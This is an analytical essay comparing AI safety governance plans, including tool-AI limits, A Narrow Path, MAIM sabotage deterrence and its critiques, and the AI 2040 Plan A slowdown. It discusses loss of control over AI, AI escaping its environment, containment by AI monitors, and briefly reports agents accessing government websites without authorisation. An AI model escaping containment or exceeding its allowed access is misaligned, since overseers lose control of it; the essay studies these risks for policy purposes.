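In Aguirre's plan, tool AI includes narrow systems, capable systems that only answer questions, and general systems at roughly human level. Developers could combine several limited components so that people can follow what passes between them. AlphaFold is an encouraging example of a narrow system because it took about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. A developer could also use half its compute for general training and half to make the model superhuman in one field.

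Aguirre accepts that some cures would take longer to arrive, but argues that people lose less by waiting than by rushing, because they can still build AGI later if they learn how to do it safely. He also cites modelling by the economist Anton Korinek and collaborators, in which automation raises wages up to a point, then makes them collapse once AI can replace workers entirely. Stopping at tool AI might preserve the wage gains and avoid the collapse, although Aguirre still expects large job losses.

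### A Narrow Path in three phases

Aguirre endorses ControlAI's plan as well, but thinks it would take more political will than his own. *A Narrow Path* relies more on outright bans and central institutions, and has three phases:

| Phase | Goal | Duration | Main institutions | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Safety | Stop anyone from building superintelligence | 20 years | National regulators that license developers | National measures reliably prevent superintelligence |
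| 1. Stability | Keep those measures from collapsing under rivalry or cheating | Not fixed | An international AI safety commission and a joint laboratory | The international system is stable |
| 2. Flourishing | Build powerful AI that stays under human control | Not fixed | Research programmes to measure and predict intelligence | None, as this is the final phase |

The later phases begin before the 20 years are over. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti, ControlAI's director, treats the 20 years as the time available to build the international institutions and lay the scientific foundations. He calls the number a "forcing function" because planning for 20 years means asking whether the measures would really hold for that long.

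Phase 0 has four main requirements. AI systems must not improve other AI systems, they must not be able to break out of the environment they run in, developers must be able to say in advance what a system can and can't do, and licences and compute limits must restrict how generally intelligent a system can be. ControlAI adds a test to catch models that become very capable with little compute. If a system outperforms human remote workers, regulators would treat it as though it had crossed a compute threshold.

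The ban on AI improving AI is the most ambitious of these. Miotti's clearest example of what it should prevent is GPT-4 helping considerably to develop GPT-5. The ban would still allow AI to transcribe a developer's meetings or design chips. In 2024 the rule would mostly have prevented a future practice. Models now write much of the code at Anthropic and OpenAI, so it would force both companies to change how they work.

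In Phase 1, the commission would monitor computing power and check that countries enforced the rules, much as the IAEA does for nuclear material. The plan also limits the total computing power of each data centre, so a cheating country would have to smuggle in more chips before it could train a forbidden model. Inspectors could calculate how long that would take.

The joint laboratory, GUARD, would do more advanced research than private companies could, under national-security protection. It would share the results with member countries once it had shown they were safe. Sharing gives countries a reason to join, but the most valuable results may also be the easiest to misuse. Miotti accepts that some results could go only to governments.

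Phase 2 depends on a science of intelligence that doesn't exist yet. Miotti compares the task to inventing the thermometer when people still judged heat by touch. With a good measure of intelligence, developers could work out where superintelligence begins and stop safely short of it. ControlAI's final phase is designed to do without superintelligence, which MIRI hopes to build eventually.

The comparison with temperature may be too optimistic. Aguirre argues that intelligence has many dimensions and that there is no single "human level". If he is right, there might not be one dividing line. The conditions for moving between phases are also vague. "The international system is stable" is a sensible goal, but governments could argue for years over whether they had reached it.

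ControlAI has since tried to win support for the Phase 0 measures country by country. Its policy brief, which any national government could use, proposes turning AI safety institutes like those in the UK and the United States into independent regulators. These regulators would license frontier developers and ban dangerous capabilities such as unauthorised replication. A government could do this without waiting for a treaty, which makes it a practical first step. But most countries have no frontier developers to license, and a regulator in China is unlikely to be independent of the Communist Party.

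### Would tools stay tools?

Both plans assume that AI can remain a tool, and one objection is that customers want agents. Someone with a broken program would rather have it fixed than read instructions for fixing it, and a company whose agents work overnight has an advantage over one whose staff must approve every step. Aguirre himself supports this objection when he writes that, as of early 2025, general AI had remained tool-like largely because it was not yet competent enough for people to trust it with complex actions.

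A capable tool is also easy to turn into an agent. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He gave a 90% chance that developers could reach human-level agency by combining existing models with known techniques.

He has several answers. Developers could train models to be bad at long-term planning, or build "oracles" that avoid questions about how to act. Liability would make agents more expensive, just as companies that transport explosives face stricter rules than those that transport furniture. Developers couldn't escape the rules by selling a chatbot and leaving customers to add the agent software, because the definition of autonomy covers systems that people can easily turn into agents.

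That definition closes the loophole, but it makes the plan much stricter than it first appears. If most strong general models are easy to convert, they belong in Tier 3 even when their developers sell them only as chatbots. Tool AI would then consist mainly of narrow systems and weaker general ones. These could still help medicine and science a great deal, but people would have to give up many of the assistants they already use.

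A company that keeps a model on its own servers can stop customers from running it as an agent, but it loses that power once it publishes the weights. Aguirre therefore wants strong restrictions on releasing powerful models. The rules also have to be international, or a country that allowed agents would gain an advantage over those that didn't.

As the objection predicts, AI companies now sell agents to ordinary subscribers as well as to businesses. If governments adopted either plan today, they might have to take popular products away from paying customers, which is harder than preventing their release.

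But agents have spread without the strict liability that Aguirre proposes, so their success doesn't show what developers would do if executives faced personal penalties. The OpenAI agents that accessed government websites without authorisation also strengthen the case for such rules. Aguirre's scheme would still allow some agents, including a limited personal assistant that is general and autonomous but below expert level. It would put a much heavier burden on agents that do expert work such as AI research, where developers have the most to gain.

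## Superintelligence Strategy: deterrence by threat of sabotage

The plans from MIRI, Aguirre and ControlAI all need governments to reach an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies on the fact that rival states can already sabotage each other's AI projects without one. If one country looked likely to get superintelligence first, they expect the others to sabotage its project. They want this threat to deter every country from trying to get there first.

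*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects three alternatives. Leaving developers alone would let terrorists get dangerous AI. A voluntary moratorium would fail because militaries want the capabilities, such as hacking, that would trigger it. A US "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence would be visible to satellites, and China would not wait for it to finish. The objection to moratoriums applies to those not backed by force. MIRI's draft agreement, published eight months later, allows force, so the two plans have more in common than they first seem to.

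The strategy combines deterrence of rival great powers, nonproliferation to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states, and competitiveness to keep a country strong in the meantime.

For nonproliferation, governments would treat AI chips like enriched uranium. They would license sales, record every resale and send inspectors to check that the chips are where their owners claim. Countries would also agree not to publish the weights of models with expert-level virology skills. Companies would protect their weights against well-funded terrorist groups but not against superpowers. Hendrycks and colleagues think security strong enough to stop a superpower would take years, drive away the many Chinese nationals who work at American AI companies and alarm rivals.

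In the paper, competitiveness mostly means making chips domestically. The West depends on Taiwan for its best AI chips, so a Chinese invasion could give China the lead in AI. Superintelligence Strategy also proposes secure drone supplies, easier visas for AI scientists, and legal duties for AI agents, such as taking reasonable care and not lying. To spread power as jobs disappear, it suggests that a state could give each citizen control over a share of its computing power, to use or lease out.

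Critics have largely accepted these two parts. The dispute is about deterrence.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues call their version of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the Cold War. (The AI Futures Project's Plan A has a related idea, mutually assured compute destruction.)

Suppose an American project is about to start what "Superintelligence Strategy" calls an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully automated recursive self-improvement. The paper gives the example of an AI researcher that works 100 times faster than a person and is copied 10,000 times. Even if overall progress were only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year.

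A US project to build superintelligence could harm China in two ways. If the United States kept control of the AI, it might develop weapons that find Chinese submarines and mobile missile launchers, or shoot down missiles China fired in retaliation, so that China's nuclear arsenal would no longer protect it. If the United States lost control, the AI would threaten China along with everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues think loss of control is the likely result of recursive self-improvement at full speed. China therefore has a reason to stop the project whether its leaders think alignment is easy or hard, which is probably the best feature of the argument.

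China would have several possible responses, in order of severity:

1. Spy on the project.
2. Sabotage it covertly, so that it slows down or produces a worse system.
3. Launch open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Attack those sites physically.
5. Widen the conflict, for example by threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that the United States could protect its project. Burying a giant data centre would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. American leaders who understood this would not start the project.

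*Superintelligence Strategy* says it does not call for attacks. It compares its analysis to Cold War work that described mutual destruction without recommending it. But it also advises states to expand their ability to carry out cyberattacks, so it recommends a policy as well as making a prediction.

*Superintelligence Strategy* says the AI superpowers are already in the standoff it calls MAIM, but in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the same authors expect it to become the default as nations recognize the possibility.

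### Keeping the standoff stable

A standoff like this could easily turn into a war, so Hendrycks and colleagues propose several precautions:

- Each side explains which projects it would find intolerable and how it would respond, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a wider conflict.
- States improve their options for cyberattack, so that leaders don't have to choose between doing nothing and firing missiles.
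- Companies build large data centres far from cities.
- Rivals get enough access to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs consumer chatbots.
- States agree not to fortify their data centres.

The last of these has a precedent. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences, because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to strike first. A fortified data centre could alarm rivals in a similar way.

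AI itself might reduce this vulnerability. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that mutual deterrence has an advantage over a race because it slows both countries down instead of speeding them up. But they warn that better surveillance and cyber defence could make covert sabotage impossible, leaving only the threat of missiles, which they consider dangerously unstable.

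### A worked example

A small game with invented numbers illustrates when the threat works. State A can hold back or race for superintelligence, and State B can do nothing or sabotage A's project.

If A races undisturbed, it has an 80% chance of succeeding, in which case A gains 10 and B loses 10. It has a 20% chance of losing control, in which case each loses 20. On average, A gains 4 and B loses 12. If B sabotages A, A loses 3 in investment and B loses 4 in the crisis that follows.

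| Illustrative payoffs | B does nothing | B sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A 0, B 0 | A −3, B −4 |
| A races | A +4, B −12 | A −3, B −4 |

If B can see the race and stop it in time, B will prefer losing 4 to losing 12, so its threat is believable. A expects −3 if it races and 0 if it doesn't, so it holds back. Neither attacks, which is the result Hendrycks and colleagues want.

If A can hide the project completely, B has nothing to respond to. A gets +4 and races.

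A project that B can see may still finish before B acts. If B has a 50% chance of stopping it in time, A's average payoff from racing is +0.5, slightly better than holding back. With these payoffs, B needs a better than 57% chance of stopping the project to deter A.

Another problem arises if B can see A's data centres but not what they are used for. If B thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that A is racing, B does better by attacking than by waiting, so it might attack even when A is probably not racing. A would then lose 3 whether it raced or not, and would have no reason to hold back. Inspections therefore have to reassure B about harmless projects as well as expose dangerous ones.

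Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents admit. Hendrycks and Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but MAIM depends on visibility, so poor visibility still weakens it as a deterrent.

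### RAND: would the threat stop anyone?

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, published one of the first detailed critiques. Mazarr restates its main points in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Neither is likely to have intelligence reliable enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious moment to start one. A country that reached superintelligence first might also be able to block the attack. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, in what the three call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

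They also question whether the threat gives a country enough reason to give in. A country that gives in loses its AI programme, but so does one that ignores the threat and is attacked, so it may as well try. In the example, if A loses only 0.5 from sabotage instead of 3, B has to succeed about 89% of the time to deter A.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come mostly from racing to superintelligence, and that an unstructured race would have the same dangers with fewer ways to control them. They add that MAIM can be useful even if a rival continues its project. The rival would have to spend heavily on defences, and it would reveal its intentions by ignoring repeated warnings. Other states could reserve their most serious threats for an intelligence recursion, which would give the rival a reason to choose a less risky route. Hendrycks and Khoja also dispute the RAND critics' claim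 that the threat of sabotage is coercive, arguing that the bid for total dominance is coercive and that sabotage would be self-defence.

This is a good defence of MAIM as a way to slow or redirect a race, but it is a weaker claim than the original one, that states could expect rivals to disable their projects. The reply also only partly addresses the problem of hundreds of targets. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier data centres are large, hot and hard to bury, and that chip supply chains are fragile. This shows that many individual sites are vulnerable, but not that a country could disable enough of them without a major war.

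### MIRI: red lines and delays

The essay MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) gives the views of its author, David Abecassis, and does not speak for the whole institute. He sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence:

1. A rival can't take the unwanted action without crossing a red line.
2. The deterring state can monitor the line.
3. It can communicate the line clearly.
4. It has the means to carry out its threat.
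5. It has the will to do so.
6. The threatened cost is greater than what the rival stands to gain.
7. The rival responds to costs and benefits.

Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as a red line. Abecassis thinks that is very late, because superintelligence might follow before anyone could react. A developer could also approach the line so gradually that no single step seemed to justify an attack. Developers often can't predict what their own next model will be able to do, and a foreign intelligence agency would find it even harder.

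Hendrycks and colleagues hope that states will use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

His other main objection is that sabotage would probably only delay a project. The Stuxnet cyberattack likely affected only about 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis describes, the United States and China often sabotage each other's AI projects, and both carry on more slowly. To deter a country that expects to dominate the world, a rival might have to threaten punishment well beyond the AI project, which is much more likely to start a war.

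Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to reach superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. They also deny that red lines have to be precise. For example, American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. The generals have not specified the exact threshold, but no rival seems willing to test it.

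The comparison is limited because everyone would notice a cyberattack that took down the power grid, while the automation of AI research has advanced without any such obvious event. A few months is also a short time for a government to detect a recursion, agree on what it has found and decide to attack a nuclear power.

Abecassis would set the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. Spies and inspectors could monitor those more easily, but countries would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja are open to earlier red lines and say that the inspections they propose would help states enforce those lines. With earlier red lines and inspections, MAIM would start to look like MIRI's treaty.

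### The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy: the nuclear comparison

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work and find that each is missing or uncertain for AI.

| Nuclear deterrence | Threat of AI sabotage |
|---|---|
| A launch is an unmistakable red line | AI advances gradually |
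| The victim can see an attack coming | A rival may hide its project, or outsiders may misjudge it |
| The victim knows who attacked | AI could help an attacker disguise itself |
| The victim can still retaliate after a first strike | Nobody knows whether it could |
| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | Sabotage may fail, and developers can rebuild or move |
| Weapons rarely escape their owner's control | An AI system might |
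| Both sides understand the situation | Few governments think in these terms yet |

They also doubt that China would dare to act. In 2018 the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer some risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. If B in the example expected to lose 15 instead of 4 from carrying out sabotage, it would do nothing, and A could safely ignore the threat.

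Hendrycks and Khoja reply that much of this criticism holds MAIM to the wrong standard. Unlike MAD, which threatens revenge after an attack, MAIM threatens to stop a project before it finishes. The saboteur therefore doesn't need to survive a first strike, and the threat can deter even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage. This deals well with two rows of the table, but it doesn't help with red lines, visibility or the chance of success, and the risk of escalation remains. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but that case again involves a country without nuclear weapons.

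The two sides also disagree about how large an AI lead could become. Wildeford and Delaney thought China was only about six months behind and could steal American models. They also expected nuclear forces to survive a first strike by a country with superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the lead may be short, but argue that a recursion could turn a few months into an enormous gap in ability.

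In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney later assigned probabilities to the steps of the argument. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence, a 60% chance that China will then take action that delays American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States will back down in response. The probability of all three is about 25%.

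That probability is far too low to make MAIM the default regime, but high enough to deserve serious preparation. The same numbers, which are one person's rough guesses, imply about a 17% chance that China attacks effectively and the United States refuses to back down. This dangerous outcome may not be much less likely than the one MAIM is supposed to produce.

### LessWrong: is the prize too big?

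A post on the forum LessWrong, *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, claims that MAIM has no stable equilibrium. Under MAD, neither side can gain by launching first, so both hold back. But superintelligence might bring an enormous or even infinite benefit, and sabotage only delays or damages a project, so the post argues that racing is always better than holding back.

As stated, this argument would justify racing even if it guaranteed a nuclear war, because any chance of an infinite payoff would outweigh any finite loss. With finite payoffs, a game like this one always has an equilibrium, although it may not be peaceful.

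A more modest version, in which B can stop A's project 90% of the time, is harder to dismiss. In the example, A holds back if it values an undisturbed race at 4, but races if it values one at more than 27. The more a government expects to gain from superintelligence, the more reliable the threat of sabotage has to be to deter it.

Hendrycks and Khoja don't mention the post, but they discuss a state that pursues superintelligence whatever the consequences. They doubt that a government would do this if it expected a strong response. If one did, gradual escalation would at least slow it down and give others clear evidence of its intentions.

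### New models and alternatives

Formal work since the reply has focused on whether a shared danger makes states more careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025; revised May 2026) finds that the danger may not do so once a race is under way.

The payoffs from the example show why. Suppose A is sure that B will race if A doesn't, and that the risk of losing control is the same whoever wins. A gets +4 on average if it wins the race and −12 if B does, a difference of 16. If loss of control were a hundred times worse, so that each side lost 2,000, A's averages would fall to −392 and −408. A would still race, because both averages fall by the same amount and the difference is still 16.

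Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the expected harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. Their model covers the period before a race begins. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that shared risks could create conditions for cooperation. Cooperation therefore depends heavily on whether each government believes the other has already committed to racing. A credible threat of sabotage could help, because a country could then hold back without letting its rival win.

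Several policy responses are meant to make the threat unnecessary. Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, keep investing in AI and protect their societies against AI-related threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of winning or restricting the race.

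Mazarr wants to disperse and harden AI infrastructure so that no first strike can succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja would see heavy hardening as a provocation. They disagree largely because they have different views of takeoff. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small and uneven steps, with no moment when one country suddenly gains total control. In that case, the problem would be manageable and attacking data centres would be reckless. But if AI can replace a company's entire research staff in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues forecast, governments may have to act before they know whether Mazarr is right.

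*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) looks at how the United States could reassure its rivals, for example by training its AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty. Delaney considers a similar idea but points out that the usual international pressures might no longer constrain a country that had gained overwhelming power. Reassurance would be more convincing if outsiders could check that the restrictions were still in place.

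The newest paper on the subject, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), focuses more on the risk of provoking a race that hasn't fully begun. It argues that China does not yet seem set on racing to superintelligence, and that the United States should work on AI safety, both alone and with others, and avoid giving China a reason to start. It also notes that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two countries could each believe they would win a war. Even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make leaders quick to attack in a crisis.

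### What comes after deterrence

Hendrycks and colleagues do not want the standoff to last for decades. They hope countries will grow richer from ordinary AI in the meantime and that relations between them will improve. States that wanted more capable AI would have a reason to accept inspections, since openness would protect them from sabotage. Eventually, several countries would jointly supervise a slow intelligence recursion that leads to superintelligence, and they would share the benefits under a negotiated deal.

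The paper covers this stage in only a few sentences. It does not specify which countries would supervise the project, how they would make decisions or what evidence they would need before starting. Its closest thing to an exit condition is a low tolerance for risk. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million, and Hendrycks and colleagues want to stay near that level. Nobody can yet estimate the risk from a recursion nearly as precisely as physicists could calculate the risk from the bomb, so governments could not know whether they had met the standard.

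Members of the joint project would also be tempted to cheat. Careful human review would slow the recursion considerably, so a member that left with the latest models and skipped the reviews could pull ahead. Tan finds that verification slows a race during development, but that the situation becomes unstable near the end, when one side could break out. Sharing the benefits reduces the temptation, so members would probably have to agree on how to share them before the recursion began.

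## AI 2040: Plan A, a joint slowdown by the United States and China

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is about how rival countries might eventually build superintelligence together, which *Superintelligence Strategy* covers in only a few sentences. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, slow AI development for about a decade, and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

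The scenario is a recommendation that its authors don't expect governments to follow. They put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Kokotajlo. The AI Futures Project does think that if governments adopted the main policies, events would go roughly as the story describes. In the story, American leaders make only good decisions because the plot depends on it, while everyone else acts as they naturally would, including trying to thwart America when it suits them, as Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A*.

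Kokotajlo estimates that Plan A would have roughly a 15% chance of ending in total catastrophe even if governments carried it out. He defends it as the least bad plan he knows of.

### From 2027 to 2040

| Period | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | AI agents improve but still need human managers. AI becomes the top issue in the 2028 US election |
| 2029 | The United States and China make the deal. Companies stop new training runs for about six months while engineers and inspectors prepare the data centres |
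| 2030 to mid-2030s | Training resumes under a shared limit on capabilities, which rises over time |
| Mid-2030s | Development pauses at AI about as good as the top human experts |
| 2040 | People trust AI systems enough to give them some control over government, and superintelligence follows |

This pace is slow only compared with an uncontrolled takeoff. Economic output roughly doubles every year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs. The government pays every citizen a dividend that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. These numbers depend heavily on how quickly robots can build more robots. In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, a sympathetic reader wishes the authors had explained that forecast in more detail.

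Plan A sets the mid-2030s pause at a level of AI that its authors think could transform the economy and do excellent research, but that people could still contain. The AI systems would work inside guarded data centres, where AI systems from other companies and countries would watch everything they did. Human experts would keep testing the defences, but these measures would not contain a superintelligence.

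Researchers would first use these systems to build AIs they could trust more, then have huge numbers of those AIs work on alignment. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in a decade, but he finds it plausible that a billion aligned AI researchers, each thinking 100 times faster than a person, could do it in a few years.

The plan's exit condition is that people are very certain the AI systems are aligned. They would then give those systems the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while elected and party leaders kept control of ordinary policy. Superintelligence arrives soon afterwards in the scenario, but Alexander says this is mainly to keep the story moving. He thinks people should wait until 2100 if the aligned systems advise it.

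### Total research transparency

Companies would have to publish almost everything about how they train frontier models, including architectures, training methods, alignment techniques and live logs from their research data centres. Customers' conversations would stay private. The weights would also stay secret, because a hidden project could use them and anyone who downloads a model can strip its safeguards.

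Kokotajlo pushed for the rule requiring public logs, while some of his co-authors thought ordinary auditing would be enough. If auditors visit once a month, a company has a month between visits to do something reckless. A small audit team might also mistake dangerous training for harmless alignment research. Public logs would let academics, foreign governments and rival companies check the work, and rivals would have an incentive to catch a competitor breaking the rules. Voters could find out whether a company had trained its chatbot to favour a candidate.

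Publication would also help dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. The authors want this because they fear that one or two companies could control all the most capable AI. A six-month lead matters much less when nobody can use rapid recursive self-improvement, which the scenario calls an intelligence explosion, to turn it into an enormous one.

### Finding and monitoring the chips

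The two governments would first declare their AI chips and let each other inspect them. AI 2040 estimates that the declarations, inspections and sales records would together account for 98.5% of existing chips. Factories would send new chips only to licensed sites that both countries could monitor.

Existing data centres would get equipment that prevents them from training new models but still lets them run finished ones. Training would move to new sites with built-in monitoring. Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. A crash programme to get these systems working might take six to eighteen months.

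He says the plan doesn't have to wait for this technology, because inspectors could go to the data centres today and check by touch that the chips are cold and switched off. The MIRI researchers also think physical inspections are ready to use, but switching off the chips would cut off everyone who relies on them.

Smuggling is a less obvious obstacle. If the Chinese government doesn't know where all the smuggled chips are, it can't prove to the United States that it has declared every chip in the country, even if it sincerely wants a deal. Kokotajlo therefore thinks the United States should either enforce its chip export restrictions properly or repeal them.

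### How fast capabilities may rise

Both countries would raise the limit on capabilities at the same time and by the same amount. Companies would improve their models mainly by using more compute, while governments held back new algorithms. Kokotajlo suspects that larger versions of familiar systems are only slightly riskier, whereas the methods that kept those systems under control could fail on a new kind of system. Added compute is also easier to reverse, because governments can destroy chips but can't make researchers forget an algorithm.

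Each country would regulate its own companies, with no global regulator. Other countries would watch the published research and object if something worried them. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this the main way the regime would settle its rules.

Kokotajlo gives the example of a company, perhaps Chinese, developing AI that learns continually on the job. The technique might make AI much more capable and defeat existing alignment methods. If the Chinese regulator refused to stop the work, the United States could threaten tariffs or other penalties. It would consider destroying China's compute only if it found the project terrifying. In practice, then, AI development would be limited to what the major powers could tolerate.

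"AI 2040: Plan A" says the plan's most likely failure is that a regulator mistakenly approves a dangerous AI system. Kokotajlo worries most about the early years, when regulators have had little time to learn.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

If a deal that lets countries keep building data centres collapsed after several years, everyone could resume the race with far more compute than before. Plan A proposes that each side be able to destroy the other's new data centres, so that a collapse would return both countries to roughly where they started.

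One method is to build a remote switch into the chips. American chips would stop working unless they kept receiving a code from China, and Chinese chips would need one from the United States. The other method is to build each country's new data centres near the other's territory. In the scenario, the United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese sites, and the Chinese operators would destroy their chips to prevent their capture. Kokotajlo would use both methods. He doesn't insist on Canada or Mongolia, and expects that some country would accept the role for money and influence.

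Hendrycks complained in a comment on the launch announcement that the scenario does not mention MAIM, which he considers the more general version of mutually assured compute destruction. He said he had raised this with the authors before publication, and that the omission "would constitute plagiarism in any other context". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also calls mutually assured compute destruction "a version of MAIM" in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

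The complaint about credit seems fair, because both ideas rely on rivals being able to disable each other's AI projects. But Plan A adds the idea that both sides deliberately put data centres within each other's reach. These would be much easier to destroy than the homeland sites RAND's critics had in mind, and destroying them would carry less risk of a wider war.

### Plans B, C, D and S

The scenario also describes four other courses that an American president might take.

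| Plan | What the United States does | How the authors see it |
|---|---|---|
| D ("default") | Lets companies race through an intelligence explosion | Kokotajlo thinks losing control is more likely than not under race conditions |
| C ("burn the lead") | Adds safeguards, but only as far as it can without falling behind China | The delay is at most a few months, too short for serious safeguards |
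| B | Does the same, and sabotages Chinese AI to extend its lead | This gains some time but escalates the conflict |
| S ("shut it all down") | Agrees with other countries to halt frontier development | A serious alternative, but it could plausibly collapse within about a decade |

In the short stories about Plans B, C and D, negotiations fail because the United States won't let China verify US compliance.

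Plan A's closest competitor is Plan S, which resembles MIRI's halt. AI 2040 prefers Plan A because its authors expect any treaty to break down eventually and want as much progress on alignment as possible by then. They would lean towards Plan S if they came to believe that a deal could last for decades, or that somewhat stronger AI would be little help with safety research. Their favourite version of Plan S is a pause of several years followed by a careful restart, so the two plans can be quite similar.

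### A hidden data centre in China

AI 2040: Plan A analyzes a case in which the Chinese government cheats by building a secret AI project beneath a hydroelectric power station. It works out how much power the project would need, how smuggled chips could reach it and how fast it could make progress.

The first defence is the scarcity of chips. If inspectors have accounted for 98.5% of them, a hidden project has at most the remaining 1.5% and can't easily get more. Larsen estimates that an intelligence explosion takes about six times as long with a tenth of the compute, with an 80% confidence range of 3.5 to 8 times. Extending his estimate to 1.5% of the compute, a hidden project would take about 26 years, with a range of roughly 10 to 44, to do what an unrestricted project does in one. This extrapolation is crude, but it fits Plan A's conclusion that a hidden project would need more than a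 decade.

Kokotajlo argues that anyone who thinks a small hidden project could succeed in two years should fear the present race even more, because a company with vastly more chips could then succeed in months. He is right that this makes the status quo look worse, but the hidden project would still be just as dangerous to the deal.

The second defence is keeping the weights of the best models secret. The new data centres would have such slow outside connections that copying the weights over the network would take decades. This matters most during the mid-2030s pause. In the authors' default forecast, going from AI that beats top experts to superintelligence takes only two months. By the same crude scaling, a hidden project that stole a model that beats top experts might reach superintelligence in a little over four years, less time than the pause lasts. The security would therefore have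 to hold almost perfectly for years.

The open projects could also speed up if they suspected a hidden competitor. But speeding up would give the competitor more research to copy, so Kokotajlo wants them to use this option carefully. Larsen acknowledges that the team had different intuitions about hidden projects and remains quite uncertain.

A country could also leave the deal openly. Kokotajlo imagines a new American president who is enthusiastic about AI, at a time when alignment research has made real progress. American companies say they can now build superintelligence safely, and they begin recursive self-improvement. China and Europe can see this. If they are frightened enough, they destroy the American data centres, and the United States destroys China's in return. If they think things will probably be fine, they may be unwilling to wreck the world economy to stop it, and the United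 States goes ahead.

### Davidson's "dry tinder" objection

Tom Davidson, who gave the authors feedback on a draft, examines this danger in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. He compares Plan A to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with wooden buildings. The fire is an intelligence explosion, and the wood is the compute that companies build during the deal.

Total compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Davidson uses AI 2040's estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2033, the explosion would therefore go about 25 times faster than without a deal, and a year of progress might take two weeks. If it broke down in 2040, the explosion would go about 600 times faster, and a year of progress might take less than a day. More countries and companies would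 also be able to start an intelligence explosion, and they could immediately use every algorithm that companies had published but governments had banned.

A reader of Davidson's post objected that adding chips doesn't speed up some steps. If an experiment takes a week, the project has to wait a week. This makes the one-day figure hard to believe, but even two months would give governments very little time to respond.

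Success then depends on destroying the compute in time. Davidson doubts that countries could reliably detect a violation within days, particularly if the cheating country had millions of expert-level AI systems looking for weaknesses in the monitoring. That country might also disable the switches in its chips or send troops to defend its data centres.

Above all, he doubts that governments would destroy a cheating country's compute. The cheat would destroy the other country's compute in return, and fear of this could prevent punishment under Plan A, just as fear of retaliation prevents a nuclear attack. By the late 2030s, most of the economy might depend on AI and robots. The punishing country would also have to destroy the cheat's chip factories and robots, or the cheat could quickly rebuild.

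Retaliation would hurt China's position in particular. In the scenario, China has more than half as much compute as the United States by 2040. Each country keeps a reserve of chips that its rival can't destroy, and the reserves match what the countries held before the deal. If both sides destroyed everything else, China would have only a tenth as much compute as the United States.

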